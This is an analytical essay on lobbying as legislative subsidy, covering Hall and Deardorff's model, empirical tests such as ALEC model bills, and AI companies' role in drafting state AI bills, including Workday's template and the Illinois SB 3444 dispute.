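# Lobbying as legislative subsidy and AI companies' role in drafting legislation

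## How the legislative subsidy model works

Lobbying is trying to influence the decisions of legislators and other public officials, usually on behalf of a company, trade association, union or campaign group. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, put US federal lobbying spending at $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year over the preceding decade. Political action committees (PACs), which companies and other groups use to give money to election campaigns, donated only $200 million to $250 million a year to candidates over the same period. It is hard to say what the lobbying money pays for.

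A legislative subsidy is free labour, policy information, political intelligence or draft text that a lobbyist gives a legislator to help advance a goal they share. Hall and Deardorff (2006) built a small economic model of this help in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. AI companies and their trade groups now offer it to legislators working on bills that would regulate those companies.

The model is meant to explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. In a 1963 study of American trade policy, Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter found that lobbyists worked mostly with their firm supporters and acted as "service bureaus" for them. They concluded that lobbyists had much less power than people thought. Later, more systematic research also found that lobbyists concentrate on allies, avoid enemies and visit undecided legislators infrequently.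 If the job is to win votes, this effort looks wasted, yet clients pay very well for it.

### Exchange theory and persuasion theory

Exchange theory treats lobbying as a trade of money or other favours for votes or effort. The first problem with this theory is that no court will enforce such a deal, so either side can take what it wants and give nothing in return. Stratmann (1998), in *The Market for Congressional Votes*, argued that PACs solve this problem through timing, and found that their contributions rose in the weeks around legislative events that mattered to them. Farm PACs gave shortly before key votes on farm bills, then gave again selectively after seeing how legislators voted.

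That is decent evidence that someone was trying to buy influence, but the sums are tiny. By Hall and Deardorff's reading of the results, farm PACs bought votes by increasing their contributions by only $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 during debate on the 1990 bill.

The wider evidence on whether contributions buy votes is mixed. Magee's *Why Do Political Action Committees Give Money to Candidates?* describes a study by Stephen Bronars and John Lott of members of Congress in their last term before retirement. Contributions to these members fell sharply but their voting hardly changed, which suggests that PACs had backed members who already agreed with them. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and James Snyder found that only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy votes.

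Hall and Frank Wayman had earlier proposed that contributions buy an ally's time rather than an opponent's vote. This explains why the money goes to allies, but not why such small sums would be enough. The typical PAC contribution was well under $1,000, and a legislator receives thousands of contributions in each election cycle. Neither buying votes nor buying time explains why legislators give access to groups with no money to offer. Think tanks and public interest groups such as the Cato Institute and the Center for Science in the Public Interest regularly brief legislators. Few such groups have a PAC, and many have no large membership to mobilise at election time, yet legislative offices call them to testify and sometimes seek them out.

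Persuasion theory holds that lobbying changes what legislators believe and so how they vote. The lobbyist knows something the legislator does not, perhaps how voters feel about a bill or what the bill would do, and has a reason to misrepresent it. The obvious target is an undecided legislator. David Austen-Smith and John Wright argued in 1994 that lobbyists also lobby allies, to counteract what the other side has told them. In their model, though, this applies to weak allies who might switch, and neither side has a reason to lobby firm allies.

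Hall and Deardorff also question why a legislator who only has to vote yes or no would want the long policy analyses, reports and testimony that lobbyists produce. That legislator can already draw on colleagues, party whips, committee reports, polls and the White House.

Persuasion theorists have since offered their own explanations for why groups lobby allies. *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* (Schnakenberg 2017) models a group that informs an ally so that the ally can win over less sympathetic colleagues. *Persuasive Lobbying with Allied Legislators* (Awad 2020) adds that an ally whose position is too close to the group's cannot persuade a majority. Researchers therefore can no longer distinguish persuasion theories from the subsidy model just by showing that lobbyists visit allies. Which allies they visit and what they provide are better evidence.

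### Five assumptions

Hall and Deardorff leave the legislator's opinions alone. In their model the lobbyist changes what a legislator can afford to do, through five assumptions that they take from ordinary knowledge of Congress:

1. A legislator has to work to influence policy. Writing bills and amendments, negotiating and building coalitions all take effort; voting is the cheap exception.
2. Time, staff, information and expertise are scarce, even for committee chairs.
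3. Every legislator cares about several policies at once.
4. Legislators care about some issues more than others, because of their own commitments and those of their constituents.
5. Lobbyists are specialists. They know more than the legislator about a few issues and have more time to spend on them.

In this model, an overstretched legislative office gets help from an outsider with time to spare. The outsider can write a policy brief, count likely votes before a committee meeting, warn of what other players will do, or draft the text. Ellis and Groll (2018), in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, call drafting a very common form of subsidy. In one of their cases, Citigroup supplied about 70 lines of an 85-line bill in the House Financial Services Committee. In another, lobbyists for the drug company Genentech wrote talking points that 42 House members, half from each party, submitted to the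 Congressional Record with few or no changes.

### Simple grants and matching grants

The mathematics is the standard theory of a consumer with a limited income. Let A be progress on the lobbyist's issue and O progress on everything else the legislator cares about. Progress can mean a better policy, a better chance of getting one, or the delay of a bad one. The legislator's utility, meaning how well off they consider themselves, is

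U = (O^ρ + (wA)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight that the legislator attaches to the lobbyist's issue. The parameter ρ, always below 1, describes how willing the legislator is to give up progress on one issue for progress on another. It is easier to interpret when converted to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A legislator with a high σ shifts readily towards whichever kind of progress has become easier to make, while one with a σ near zero wants the two in almost fixed proportions and hardly responds to such changes.

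The legislator has Ē hours of effort. An hour on other issues produces one unit of O, and an hour on the lobbyist's issue produces r units of A, so r measures how productive the legislator is on that issue. The lobbyist can then help in two ways. A simple grant is a fixed number of hours, ē, which arrives whatever the legislator does. A matching grant is m lobbyist hours for every hour that the legislator puts into the issue. The legislator's choices have to satisfy

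O + pA ≤ I, where p = 1/(r(1 + m)) and I = Ē + ē/(1 + m)

I is the legislator's income, measured in hours. The price p is the amount of other progress the legislator gives up for one more unit of A. Hall and Deardorff consider one form of help at a time by setting either ē or m to zero. A simple grant raises I without changing p, like cash given to a household, while a matching grant lowers p without changing I, like a discount on one product.

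"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" illustrates a simple grant with material for a floor speech that the legislator had already decided to give. The office can use the hours it saves as it likes, and it spends most of them on other things. In the paper's example of a matching grant, a lobbyist has a good idea for an amendment. The legislator likes it and tells an assistant to drop other work, develop the details with the lobbyist and gather support. The paper describes the matching grant as more realistic because only a legislator can introduce an amendment or call in a favour from a colleague, and doing so takes the legislator's own effort.

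How much progress does the lobbyist get for an hour of help? Write A₀, O₀ and I₀ for the values before any help arrives. Then:

- simple grant: A₀/I₀
- small matching grant: A₀/I₀ + rσ·O₀/I₀

Under a simple grant, the legislator splits an extra hour of help between the issue and other work in the same proportion as their own time. This holds even if the lobbyist can help only with that issue, because the legislator can move their own hours to other work. A matching grant adds a second term because each hour the legislator spends on the issue now produces more work on it. That term is positive for any legislator who was doing some other work, so the match produces more work on the issue per hour of help than the simple grant, and the advantage grows with σ.

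### A worked example

The paper gives general formulas but no numbers, so the numbers in this example are invented. Two legislators each have Ē = 100 hours, r = 1 and σ = 2. Without help, the weak ally (w = 0.25) spends 20 hours on the lobbyist's issue and the strong ally (w = 4) spends 80. The lobbyist offers either a simple grant of 10 hours or a match of m = 0.5, which adds half an hour for every hour the legislator puts in.

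| | Weak ally | Strong ally |
|---|---|---|
| Own hours on the issue, no help | 20 | 80 |
| **Simple grant of 10 hours** | | |
| Own hours on the issue | 12 | 78 |
| Extra progress | 2 | 8 |
| Extra progress per lobbyist hour | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Match of m = 0.5** | | |
| Own hours on the issue | 27.3 | 85.7 |
| Lobbyist hours used | 13.6 | 42.9 |
| Extra progress | 20.9 | 48.6 |
| Extra progress per lobbyist hour | 1.53 | 1.13 |

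If a lobbyist gives a weak ally ten hours of help as a simple grant, the legislator shifts eight of their own hours to other issues, and the lobbyist's cause gains only two. A strong ally shifts only two hours, so the cause gains eight. A lobbyist who can offer only simple grants should therefore choose the strong ally, which is the core of Hall and Deardorff's explanation of why lobbyists mostly lobby legislators who already agree with them.

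The match leads both allies to put more of their own time into the issue, but it reverses their order, with the weak ally now returning 1.53 units per lobbyist hour and the strong ally 1.13. The strong ally was going to spend 80 hours anyway, so most of the match supports work that would have happened without it, and only 20 hours remain to be drawn from other work.

Hall and Deardorff do not remark on this, but it follows from their formula. Before any help, the budget gives O₀ = I₀ − A₀/r. Substitute that into the return on a small match and it becomes

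rσ + (1 − σ)·A₀/I₀

They measure an ally's strength by the ratio A₀/I₀. The weight w would be a poor substitute, because a higher w lowers that ratio when σ is below 1. Among allies with the same r and σ, the return on a lobbyist's hour rises with the ally's strength if σ is below 1, falls if σ is above 1, and stays the same if σ is exactly 1. The strongest ally is therefore the best use of that hour in the first case and the worst in the second.

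This is a little awkward for the theory. The advice to help the strongest allies rests on the simple-grant formula, but "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" treats the matching grant as more realistic. In the paper's appendix, a match pulls effort away from other issues only when σ is above 1. The busy office where an assistant drops other work for the lobbyist's amendment must therefore have a σ above 1, and in such offices weaker allies give the better return.

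I would not conclude that lobbyists are wrong to favour strong allies.

At the same matching rate, the strong ally in the example uses three times as many lobbyist hours and produces more than twice as much total progress. If getting to know an office takes a lot of time, a lobbyist might sensibly prefer a few strong allies to many weak ones, though the model does not include that time. σ is also hard to observe. Hall and Deardorff suppose that only a lobbyist with a close, long-running relationship with a legislator could estimate it.

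### What the model predicts

Hall and Deardorff list eleven hypotheses. They predict that lobbyists will lobby their allies (H1), and their strongest allies most (H2). Lobbyists will not lobby their opponents (H3), because they cannot reduce the hours an opponent's office has for work and do not want to increase them. They will seldom lobby uncommitted legislators (H4), because they cannot tell whether the help will serve their cause or be wasted.

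Hypothesis H8 covers public interest groups, whose access to legislators exchange theory could not explain. It predicts that legislators will give access to like-minded groups even when those groups cannot help them win re-election, because a good analysis or a reliable vote count is useful whoever supplies it.

Under H10, lobbyists will favour allies who get more done per hour, such as committee leaders and members of the majority party. In the example above, suppose the weak ally becomes a committee chair and r rises from 1 to 2. The same simple grant of 10 hours now adds about 6.7 units of progress instead of 2, partly because the chair is more productive and partly because the chair chooses to spend more time on the issue now that each hour achieves more.

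The remaining hypotheses mostly concern what legislators do in response, above all that help from lobbyists will increase the participation of allies.

Persuasion models differ most clearly from the subsidy model on H2. In *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections*, Awad and Minaudier (2025) find that a connection to a legislator who doesn't control the agenda becomes more valuable as the legislator's views approach the group's, until the two are so close that no one else finds the legislator's endorsement convincing and the value drops to zero. In the subsidy model, a devoted ally can still use a lobbyist's time even if colleagues ignore that ally.

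Ellis and Groll challenge H3 and H4 from within the subsidy approach. They treat Hall and Deardorff's results as one case of a broader model, in which policymakers need resources both to find out whether a reform is a good idea and to enact it. A lobby may then subsidise someone who is undecided or opposed, hoping that better information will change their mind. It may also approach an ally but leave them less informed, by manipulating their budget so that they cannot fund research that might turn them against the reform.

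### When lobbyists seek votes instead

Hall and Deardorff say their model complements exchange theory and persuasion theory. They expect lobbyists to seek votes directly when a legislator seems to have only a weak preference on an issue, a public vote will probably settle it, and the outcome of that vote is in doubt. This happens most often just before a major committee or floor vote, but they think it is fairly uncommon overall because much of the work on a bill takes place in committee or behind the scenes, and most legislators' positions are hard to change. The review article *How Lobbying Matters* (2025) reports evidence for both money-for-access dealings and persuasion, so the older theories still explain some lobbying.

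Lobbyists can subsidize allies even in a fight over votes. A lobbyist can tell an ally which colleagues are wavering and what worries them, and leave the persuading to the ally. Comparing votes with records of the lobbyist's contacts will then underestimate the lobbyist's influence, because the legislators who changed their votes may never have met the lobbyist. *Friendly Lobbying under Time Pressure* (Awad and Minaudier, 2022) presents a model in which lobbyists choose more moderate allies as time pressure increases and, once the pressure is high enough, give their information directly to the pivotal legislator instead of using a go-between.

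Grassroots campaigns work differently, by changing how much legislators care about an issue. Suppose a health charity persuades parents that air pollution harms children with asthma. In Hall and Deardorff's account, a legislator who already favours clean air will work harder for it. A firm opponent may keep voting no but put less effort into opposing clean air measures, so that parents have less to blame them for. Only a legislator near the middle is likely to switch sides.

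Campaign contributions matter less in the subsidy model than in exchange theory. A few hundred dollars may only signal that the PAC and the legislator want the same thing. Or the money may buy limited access, such as a returned phone call, which the lobbyist can use to offer help instead of asking for a favour. Hall and Deardorff suspect that contributions have little direct effect on a legislator's effort once a study controls for lobbying. If they are right, the money buys a conversation with a legislator who already agrees, and who then works more on the shared goal but votes the same way.

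## What tests of the model have found

Richard Hall and Kristina Miler later tested that suspicion about contributions in *What Happens After the Alarm?* (2008), a study of a 1997 fight in Washington over air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed stricter limits on smog and soot. Health and environmental groups supported the limits. Manufacturers, mines and utilities opposed them, and industry spent more than $40 million on lobbying, according to reports at the time. Hall and Miler examined whether help from lobbyists led sympathetic members of Congress to press the agency harder.

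### How hard allies worked

The study covers the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee, which oversaw clean air rules. Hall and Miler counted the arguments each member made for or against the proposal in letters to the EPA and in five hearings. They also interviewed 15 of the 22 main lobbyists, six for the proposal and nine against it, and asked them how often they had contacted each member's office. They sorted allies from opponents using private ratings that the health and environmental coalition had drawn up more than a month before the lobbying began, so the lobbying cannot have shaped the ratings.

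Both sides concentrated on their allies, and allies who had more contact with lobbyists made more arguments:

| | Health and environmental groups | Industry groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with allies per contact with uncommitted members | more than 2 | more than 3 |
| Contacts with allies per contact with opponents | more than 4 | almost 6 |
| Expected arguments from an ally with no contacts | about 1 | 2.5 |
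| Expected arguments from an ally with 30 contacts | almost 4 | about 4 |

The contact ratios compare totals, so they depend partly on how many members were in each group. Contacts with uncommitted members and opponents had no detectable effect on the number of arguments.

After controlling for lobbying, Hall and Miler also found no detectable effect of campaign money, which did not lead industry's allies to argue more or its opponents to argue less. More than half the committee had received $30,000 or more from industry PACs in the previous election cycle, and one member had received $153,000. The finding counts against exchange theory, at least in this case.

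Lobbyists described much of their work as putting together data, explaining research and drafting questions for hearings. One said his coalition got "panic calls" just before hearings from young staffers who needed questions for their member to ask.

Lobbyists may have called the members who were going to be active anyway. Hall and Miler checked for this statistically, using factors such as a member's party, time on the committee and earlier press coverage on clean air to isolate differences in contact. They found no sign of the problem, but the check is not decisive because a member who was already in the news about clean air probably had more to say about it, regardless of who called.

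Hall and Miler counted the arguments members made, not the hours they worked. A lobbyist who drafts three questions for a hearing can add three arguments to the count even if the member works no harder than before. The study therefore supports the prediction that a lobbyist's help produces more progress on the lobbyist's issue, but that prediction is the same whether the help works like a simple grant or a matching grant. The study cannot show whether members took time away from other issues.

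Per contact, the health and environmental groups did at least as well as industry over the first 30 contacts. An early version of the study (Hall and Miler 2001, in *Lobbying for the Public Interest*) emphasized that finding most. The published article concludes that industry had the advantage because its lobbyists made about twice as many contacts. Industry lobbyists contacted nine members 30 times or more, while the health and environmental groups contacted only one member more than 30 times. An industry ally whom lobbyists contacted 80 times made about ten more arguments than one they never contacted.

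### Whom lobbyists contact

Hall and Miler based their questionnaire partly on earlier work by Marie Hojnacki and David Kimball. *Endogenous Cost Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Cameron 2019) lists Hojnacki and Kimball, along with Ken Kollman, among the researchers who found that lobbyists target allies. It lists about as many studies that found lobbyists targeting marginal legislators on both sides of an issue, including work by David Austen-Smith and John Wright, whose persuasion model predicts this pattern.

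The two sets of findings are compatible, since one group may lobby several kinds of legislator in the same fight. The choice of issue could also explain much of the difference, because most of these studies cover one to four issues and at most a few dozen groups. Still, the findings on marginal legislators count against the prediction that lobbyists will seldom lobby uncommitted legislators, unless most of those fights were close votes of the kind Hall and Deardorff set aside.

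De Figueiredo and Cameron's study uses more than 50,000 annual records of what interest groups spent on lobbying in 12 American states. Groups spent more when the legislature's views were further from their own. Persuasion theory predicts this, because a hostile audience takes more convincing. The finding fits the subsidy model less well, because groups have fewer allies to help in a hostile legislature, though allies trying to block a bill may need more help than usual. The records do not show which legislators the groups targeted.

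In the newest test, *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (2025), Serlin and You compared the views of interest groups with those of voters in the districts whose legislators the groups lobbied. They used surveys of hundreds of thousands of people on the environment, healthcare and immigration, and left their trade data out of the main analysis because the parties switched sides on trade. Legislators from more conservative districts attracted groups that were more conservative. In the strictest version of the analysis, when a district's views were one standard deviation further right, the groups lobbying its legislator were about 0.1 standard deviations further right.

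Simple exchange theory predicts that groups will not lobby their allies, because a group has no reason to pay for a vote it will get anyway. This is hard to test because federal law does not require lobbyists to disclose which legislators they meet, so Serlin and You inferred contacts from lobbyists' personal campaign contributions. In 2013, for example, a lobbyist working for ExxonMobil on environmental issues gave money to Senator Tim Kaine, so the data connect ExxonMobil with Kaine. This method may record contacts that never happened, since lobbyists may give to politicians they like without lobbying them for every client. However, Serlin and You found that the inferred connections were correlated with lobbying on bills the legislator sponsored, which makes the measure more believable.

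Even perfect records of contact would not rule out that groups brief allies so that the allies can persuade other legislators. In Schnakenberg's model, groups do this because access takes resources, and briefing one ally takes fewer than meeting every doubtful member. The group can also tailor its message to whichever majority looks easiest to assemble. This can happen even when the ally has plenty of time and staff and the group does none of the ally's work.

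Hall and Miler come closer than most to separating subsidy from persuasion, because the members they studied were mainly pressuring an agency, which did not require a majority of their colleagues. Even in that study, lobbyists on both sides said they had tried to persuade weakly committed members to sign letters that more active members had written.

### Whose text legislators use

Unlike meetings, draft text leaves a written record. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is a conservative, business-backed group that produces model bills, templates for legislators to adapt and introduce. In the early 2010s, ALEC counted about 2,000 state legislators as members, most of them Republicans. They paid $50 a year, while companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. Legislators and companies approve the bills together in task forces, and ALEC also answers research questions and supplies expert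 witnesses.

Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, tested whether legislators with fewer resources rely on ALEC more. He used a survey of legislators in 49 states and a leaked internal scorecard that credited ALEC with 231 new state laws in 1995. His model predicts about two ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the most time on policy relative to campaigning and constituency work, and 14 in the state whose legislators spent the least. The median state passed three such laws.

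A second analysis covers 1,236 legislators in ten states. Comparable staffing figures for each legislator were hard to find, so Hertel-Fernandez counted committee leadership posts, which usually bring more staff and expertise. Legislators with no such post took about 17% of the bills they sponsored from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more, so legislators with fewer resources did rely more on ALEC bills. However, the study matched bills to templates and did not measure how much wording they shared.

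This seems to clash with the prediction that lobbyists favour productive allies such as committee leaders. In the EPA fight, 20 contacts with industry lobbyists had about three times as much effect on a subcommittee chair as on an ordinary subcommittee member. The difference may come from the kind of help lobbyists give. A lobbyist's time is limited, so it makes sense to spend it where it achieves most. Sending a model bill to another legislator takes almost no extra work, and legislators who cannot write their own bills have the most use for it. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon legislator whose only staff were his wife, working half-time, and an aide working three days a week, called ALEC "a great resource".

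Conservatives also used more ALEC bills, as a theory about allies would predict. Hertel-Fernandez also argues that a lack of resources matters most among conservatives. For the most conservative legislators, the predicted share of ALEC bills falls from 35% with no leadership posts to 10% with three or more, while for the most liberal it barely changes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in both analyses the regression term that tests the claim directly is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Much of the pattern probably comes from the form of the regressions, in which the effects of different factors roughly multiply.

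Some legislators who introduced ALEC bills were not the group's allies. Patrick Hope, who co-chaired a progressive caucus in Virginia, said that some of its members introduced ALEC bills because the bills seemed pro-business and nobody had explained how they might affect workers. Hall and Deardorff's model assumes that legislators know what they want and lack only the time to pursue it, but Hope's colleagues also lacked the information to tell whether they shared ALEC's goal.

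ALEC gives no campaign contributions, which makes it a useful case for separating subsidies from exchange. The separation is imperfect because its corporate members often sponsor parties at its conferences and pay for legislators to attend. The main data cover a single year and come from ALEC's own records, though Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all the laws ALEC claimed in the ten states he checked.

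Later work compares the wording of bills directly. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, built a dataset from nearly 1,000 leaked model bills. Brookings' *ALEC's Influence over Lawmaking in State Legislatures*, a text analysis of the 2011–2012 session, found that legislators introduced ALEC bills word for word at a "non-trivial rate" and that these bills were more likely than most to become law. Their higher passage rate may be due as much to their sponsors as to ALEC's drafting.

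### How a policymaker can attract a subsidy

In Hall and Deardorff's model, the lobbyist decides whom to help and the legislator responds. Ellis and Groll let the policymaker act strategically too. As an invented example, suppose a policymaker has a budget of 10, research into a reform costs 4, and enacting it costs 8. The policymaker can afford either but not both. The lobby wants the reform whatever the research finds.

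If the policymaker does the research and it supports the reform, 6 is left in the budget and the reform costs 8. The lobby will supply the missing 2 if the reform is worth at least that much to it. Expecting this help makes the research more attractive to the policymaker. Ellis and Groll prove that a policymaker with a tight budget will therefore do research in some cases where a richer one would act on existing beliefs. A policymaker with a budget of 12 would pay the full cost of the reform and receive nothing from the lobby.

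A lobby can also gain from being short of money. Suppose a policymaker leans towards the reform but would like to check first, and checking would leave too little money to pay for the reform. If the lobby has already spent its money on its own study, it cannot cover the shortfall, so the policymaker may go ahead without checking. The study can have this effect even if it is too weak to change anyone's mind.

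This makes the evidence on effort harder to interpret. Policymakers may be active because they received help, or they may have spent their own resources first because they expected help later. Financial records can also mislead. A policymaker who accepts support and then changes position looks bought, but may have been persuaded by research that the support made possible. Ellis and Groll back their model with examples and earlier studies but do not test it statistically. One example is the drug company Merck, which supplied information, drafted legislation and ran marketing campaigns for its vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer. Within a year, 24 states had proposed bills to make the vaccine mandatory for teenage girls, and policymakers admitted that they had relied mostly on Merck's efforts.

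### What legislators stop working on

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig objects that subsidies shift what legislators work on, even without bribery. A legislator who cares about both broadband and prison conditions will probably find many lobbyists ready to help with the first and few with the second. The legislator may then spend most of the year on broadband without ever voting against their own beliefs.

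The matching-grant model allows for much of this. The grant always tilts what the legislator achieves towards the lobbyist's issue. When the legislator shifts readily between issues (σ above 1), the grant also takes hours from other issues, about seven for the weak ally in the earlier example. If σ is below 1, other issues gain a little from the time the match saves, but the lobbyist's issue gains proportionally more.

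A simple grant can change the balance across a legislature, because legislators whose interests attract lobbyists get more done than other legislators. It does not change the balance within one office.

Hall and Miler accept much of the objection. They warn that legislators' priorities in overseeing agencies may become "skewed toward relatively resource-rich interests" even if their votes do not.

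Serlin and You found that legislators who attracted more lobbying on an issue were more effective at advancing bills on it and less effective on other issues. Lessig would expect the second result, but it depends on how Serlin and You set up the analysis. They found no evidence that lobbying draws legislators away from the issues their constituents care about most, but they chose policy areas prominent enough to appear in large national surveys. Lobbyists probably have more influence over priorities on technical subjects that few voters follow.

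## Bills and testimony supplied by AI companies

Rules for software that screens job applicants are one such subject. More than half of the Fortune 500 use human resources software from Workday, which says it has helped lay the groundwork for AI regulation since 2019. By early 2024 Workday had written a confidential model bill on automated decisions, and the bill circulated widely among state legislators and their aides. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared a copy with bills introduced that January and February and found close matches in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

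### Workday's model bill

The most disputed clause limits the law to software that a company has built, marketed or modified to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". Bills in at least six states contained this clause with only slight changes.

If an employer's software ranks 500 applicants and a manager interviews the top 20, the employer can say that the manager made the decision and the rules do not apply, even though the software ruled out 480 people. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the clause "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that an employer who claimed the exemption would not have to tell workers about the tool. The model bill also gave workers no right to sue and relied on impact assessments that companies could conduct themselves, without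 independent audits.

Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions controlled by AI from those in which an informed human stays in control and is accountable. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and pointed out that the California bill gave enforcement to the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department. The distinction is reasonable, but the employer decides which category its own software falls into, and an attorney general with a small staff is unlikely to check many employers. Workday also had a direct interest in the issue, since a rejected job applicant was suing it for discrimination over its hiring software. The company said the suit had no merit.

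James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, had sponsored a data privacy law that many other states copied, and he was running a working group of legislators from several states to do the same for AI. He told The Record that he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. Another Workday executive presented the company's proposals to the group in March 2024. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative, said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies. He wanted legislatures to cooperate so that companies would not face conflicting laws.

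Workday's lobbyist Chandler Morse, like Maroney, was urging legislators to harmonise their bills, so the two look like allies in Hall and Deardorff's sense. Maroney was an especially useful ally because help given to him could reach legislators in many states. Another Workday lobbyist, Jarrell Cook, told Washington legislators that most of them had not run for office thinking about AI as often as the company does. His remark is close to the subsidy model's assumption that lobbyists are specialists.

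The model fits the details less well, since its single measure of progress leaves them out. Maroney and Shavers wanted matching rules, which any common template would have given them, but this one also contained the "controlling factor" clause. A legislator can share a company's general aim and still have no view on a clause that determines how much the law does.

California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced her bill, AB 2930, in a press release that quoted Morse as saying Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development". After amendments, the company changed its position from "endorse" to "support if amended", according to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*, and Morse called the situation disappointing. Workday could withdraw its public support but could not stop Bauer-Kahan from changing the text, which counts against the idea that its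 help had secured her loyalty.

### Counting copied sentences

In a larger comparison from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compared three model bills with 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. The model bills came from Workday, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and ALEC, which finished its version in August 2024.

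They split each text into sentences, dropped those under ten words, and scored each pair by how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences scored 80% or higher.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York 1, Oklahoma 1, Rhode Island 1, Washington 1 |
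| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5, Illinois 2, Massachusetts 2, New York 2, Washington 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana 1, North Carolina 1, Texas 1, Utah 1 |

Workday's nine matches are 0.5% of the sample, but that figure understates the company's reach because roughly 30% of the bills mainly set up task forces. Pham and colleagues classify 319 bills as regulating AI systems to protect consumers. If all nine matches are in that group, they make up just under 3% of it.

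The civil rights template matched more bills than Workday's did, which fits the prediction that public interest groups can supply useful help without campaign money. But it is also longer, so it has more sentences that can match. The ACLU had endorsed one of the template's five matches in Congress, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, and an ACLU lawyer had criticised Workday's template in the press. The ACLU was therefore not neutral, but the matching rule was the same for all three model bills.

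The researchers suggest that news coverage and opposition may partly explain the drop in Workday matches in 2025. The counts are small enough, with five bills in one year and one in the next few months, that chance could also explain it.

Text matching also cannot show who copied whom. Three of the Workday matches date from 2023, before the template became public in March 2024. Pham and colleagues say Workday may already have shared its text privately, or may have borrowed from those bills when it wrote the template. Four of the nine matches come from Illinois and Rhode Island, and Workday said in 2024 that it had not lobbied on AI in either state. Legislators there may have taken the language from another state's bill.

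The method can also miss influence. Connecticut's bill fell below the threshold, even though Maroney had confirmed that Workday sent him its draft. A clause shorter than ten sentences can still matter a great deal. The researchers also used only the latest version of each bill, so an amendment could have removed the evidence.

The opposite error is also possible. If a legislator changed "the controlling factor" to "a factor", the law would cover far more software, but the sentence would still score above 80%. The bill would count as similar to Workday's despite dropping the limit that critics objected to.

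### OpenAI and Anthropic in Illinois

In Illinois in 2026, the two companies at first backed rival bills. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on AI and social media, introduced SB 3444 in February. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing.

The bill would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land (2026). The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting largely on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would be protected, even if it had been careless, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or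 recklessly.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*) that the standard was uncommon for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

It is unclear who drafted SB 3444. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) calls it "an initiative of OpenAI", which suggests that the company requested or promoted the bill but does not establish that it wrote the text. The copy published by the Illinois General Assembly names only Cunningham. Settling the question would require a company draft to compare with the bill, like the Workday draft that The Record had.

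OpenAI certainly supplied testimony. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified for the bill in April. She warned against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules and argued that state laws work when they lead towards a federal system. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology trade group, told the subcommittee that Illinois risked becoming a "compliance outlier" that some companies might leave.

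Legislators also heard from the other side. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told them that leading developers' own safety tests suggested their models might help novices build biological weapons. He also reported polling that showed most Illinoisans wanted AI regulation. Company lobbyists offer the same kinds of help, policy information and political intelligence. It was useful to the senators, who got through nearly four dozen AI bills in two long hearings.

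Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It backed SB 3261, sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen. That bill would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report serious incidents. According to Munis, it would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

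Cunningham soon gave up on the shield, telling Politico in a mid-April email that "sweeping liability relief" was "highly unlikely" to be in the final bill. A month later, Niedermeyer said in written testimony, quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), that OpenAI did not support the shield. She said OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on liability for an endorsement.

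That explanation is hard to accept in full. The shield was the bill's central provision and came first in the official summary. When reporters asked about the bill in April, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We support approaches like this," and mentioned no reservations. The shield may have been a starting point for negotiation, or the company may have changed its mind after the criticism.

Both companies then endorsed SB 315, the centrepiece of an eight-bill package that Senate Democrats announced on 13 May. The bill would require AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone was at risk of death or serious injury. It would also require them to hire an outside auditor every year. California and New York had passed similar laws without the audits. New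 York's original bill had included them, but legislators removed them after industry opposition.

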